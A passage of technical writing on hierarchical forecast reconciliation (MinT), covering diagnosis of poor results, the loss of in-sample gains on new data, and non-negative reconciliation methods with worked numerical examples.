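The 80 per cent level had the lower cost at all 28 origins, while the expected value had the lower squared error at 19 of them. Hu and Kang did not compare the costs of reconciled and unreconciled forecasts, so their test does not show whether reconciliation leads to better decisions. A firm can check this by applying its stocking rule to both sets of forecasts at every origin and comparing the total costs.

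Safety levels should not add up the way the forecasts do. In the sales example after MinT, with normal errors, sales have a 95 per cent chance of staying below 67.8 in region A, 44.5 in region B and 109.4 in total. The regional levels sum to 112.3, which is more than the level for the total, because the two regions rarely both have very high sales in the same month. Forcing the three levels to add up would make at least one of them wrong.

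### Diagnosing a poor result

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The total gets worse while lower levels improve | Wrong weights, or bias | Regress the reconciled errors on the gap |
| Gains in sample vanish out of sample | Too few errors to estimate W | See whether OLS and WLS keep their gains |
| Reconciled forecasts turn negative | A large downward adjustment to a small forecast | Compare the adjustment with the base forecast and inspect the weights |

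Reconciliation can improve the regional forecasts but make the total worse, because small errors in the regional weights can add up in the total. Suppose MinT should add 0.6 of the gap to region A and 0.2 to region B, where the gap is the total's base forecast minus the sum of the regional ones. If a poor estimate of W makes both shares 0.15 too low, the error variance still falls from 12 to 8.6 for A and from 5 to 4.8 for B. But the total's forecast moves by half of the gap instead of a fifth, and its error variance rises from 11 to 11.5.

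To confirm the cause, the forecaster regresses the total's reconciled out-of-sample errors on the gaps:

```
error of T after reconciliation = a + s × gap + u
```

With the right weights and no bias, the intercept a and the slope s are both zero. A nonzero slope means the weights are wrong, and in this example it would be 0.3. If the weights are right but head office's forecast is always 10 units too high, the slope is zero and the intercept is −8. The firm would need about four years of monthly errors for a slope of 0.3 to reach a t-statistic of 2. If the problem appears only at longer horizons, the forecaster should run a separate regression for each horizon, because a W estimated from one-month-ahead errors may not suit the longer ones.

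Methods that learn the mapping can have the same problem. In the rail test, a reconciler that used random forests, which average many decision trees, lowered the flows' mean squared error by 0.8 per cent but raised that of the station totals by 0.7 per cent. *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* (Spiliotis, Abolghasemi and colleagues, 2020) proposed this type of method with a separate model for each bottom series. Fitting the models separately does not penalise errors that accumulate in the sums.

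**In-sample gains can disappear in new data.** The trace that MinT(Sample) minimises is the average squared error on the data used to estimate W, so no other mapping that satisfies the constraint can do better on those data. In the sales example, with six months of errors, the expected trace is 19.7 in sample and 29.5 in new data. The base forecasts' trace is 28, so reconciliation appears to reduce the error by 30 per cent in sample but is expected to increase it by 5 per cent in new data.

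The simulations by Neubauer and Filzmoser show the same pattern. For quarterly series that tend to reverse direction, with a strongly negative φ, the mean squared error over both levels changed as follows:

| Years of data | MinT(Sample), in sample | MinT(Sample), new data | Bottom-up, in sample | Bottom-up, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4% | +10% | +7% | −8% |
| 50 | −4% | −1% | +1% | −7% |
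| 100 | −3% | −3% | −2% | −6% |

If OLS and WLS keep their gains in new data and only MinT(Sample) loses them, the estimate of W is too noisy. If every method gets worse, the cause is more likely to be the base models or a change in the data. For a series of Australian wool production with 23 years of training data, MinT(Sample) reduced the error by 25 per cent in sample but raised it by 129 per cent in new data. Bottom-up also raised the error in new data, by 105 per cent, so a noisy W cannot be the whole explanation.

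Spiliotis, Abolghasemi and colleagues train their reconciler on rolling out-of-sample forecasts, which avoids in-sample errors. A MinT user can likewise estimate W from rolling out-of-sample forecast errors.

### Negative forecasts

MinT's formula has no lower limit, so it can return negative forecasts, such as the 53, 54 and −1 it gave earlier for base forecasts of 51, 60 and 1. The weights in that example are correct, but B's base forecast is smaller than the share of the gap subtracted from it. If a weight is below 0 or above 1, a noisy estimate of W may be responsible, and the forecaster can check whether the negative value disappears with a diagonal matrix.

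Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman (2020), in *Optimal non-negative forecast reconciliation*, add the missing limit to the least squares problem that MinT solves:

```
minimise over b:   (ŷ − Sb)ᵀW⁻¹(ŷ − Sb)
subject to:        b ≥ 0
```

If MinT's forecasts are already non-negative, they also solve this program. Otherwise, the program holds some bottom-level forecasts at zero and recomputes the others. In the example, it holds B at zero and lowers A slightly, which gives 53.7 for both T and A. With many series, the hard part is finding which ones to hold at zero. Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman compared three algorithms and found that block principal pivoting, which moves whole groups of series on or off the zero limit at once, was the fastest. Requiring non-negative forecasts made them slightly more accurate at the most detailed level and slightly less accurate for the aggregates.

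A simpler method sets negative bottom-level forecasts to zero and sums again, which gives 54, 54 and 0. Girolimetto (2025), in *Non-negative forecast reconciliation*, found this method nearly as accurate on Australian tourism data, with almost no computation. But setting negative forecasts to zero can only raise the aggregates. If 1,000 small series each have a forecast of −0.2, it adds 200 units to the total.

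With the limit, reconciliation is no longer a linear mapping, because the adjustment depends on which forecasts reach zero. It can also introduce bias. Suppose that sales average 61 in total, 60 in A and 1 in B, and that the forecast for T is 51 in half of the months and 71 in the other half, while the regional forecasts are always 60 and 1:

| Base forecasts (T, A, B) | MinT | MinT with the limit |
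|---|---|---|
| 51, 60, 1 | 53, 54, −1 | 53.7, 53.7, 0 |
| 71, 60, 1 | 69, 66, 3 | 69, 66, 3 |
| Average: 61, 60, 1 | 61, 60, 1 | 61.4, 59.9, 1.5 |

The base forecasts are right on average, and so are MinT's. With the limit, the average forecast for B is 1.5 instead of 1, because the program raises the low forecasts and leaves the high ones unchanged. No single matrix G can reproduce the program's results. A matrix would turn the average of the two sets of base forecasts into the average of the two sets of reconciled forecasts, where B is 1.5. But the average base forecasts, 61, 60 and 1, already add up, and the program leaves them unchanged.

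The forecasts can be more accurate despite the bias. Actual sales are never negative, so moving the forecasts to the nearest non-negative point, with distance measured by W⁻¹, never increases the weighted squared error used in MinT's guarantee, but the ordinary squared error can rise in some months. The usual formula for the reconciled error covariance matrix, SGWGᵀSᵀ, no longer applies, so the firm should check its prediction intervals against the errors from the rolling test.
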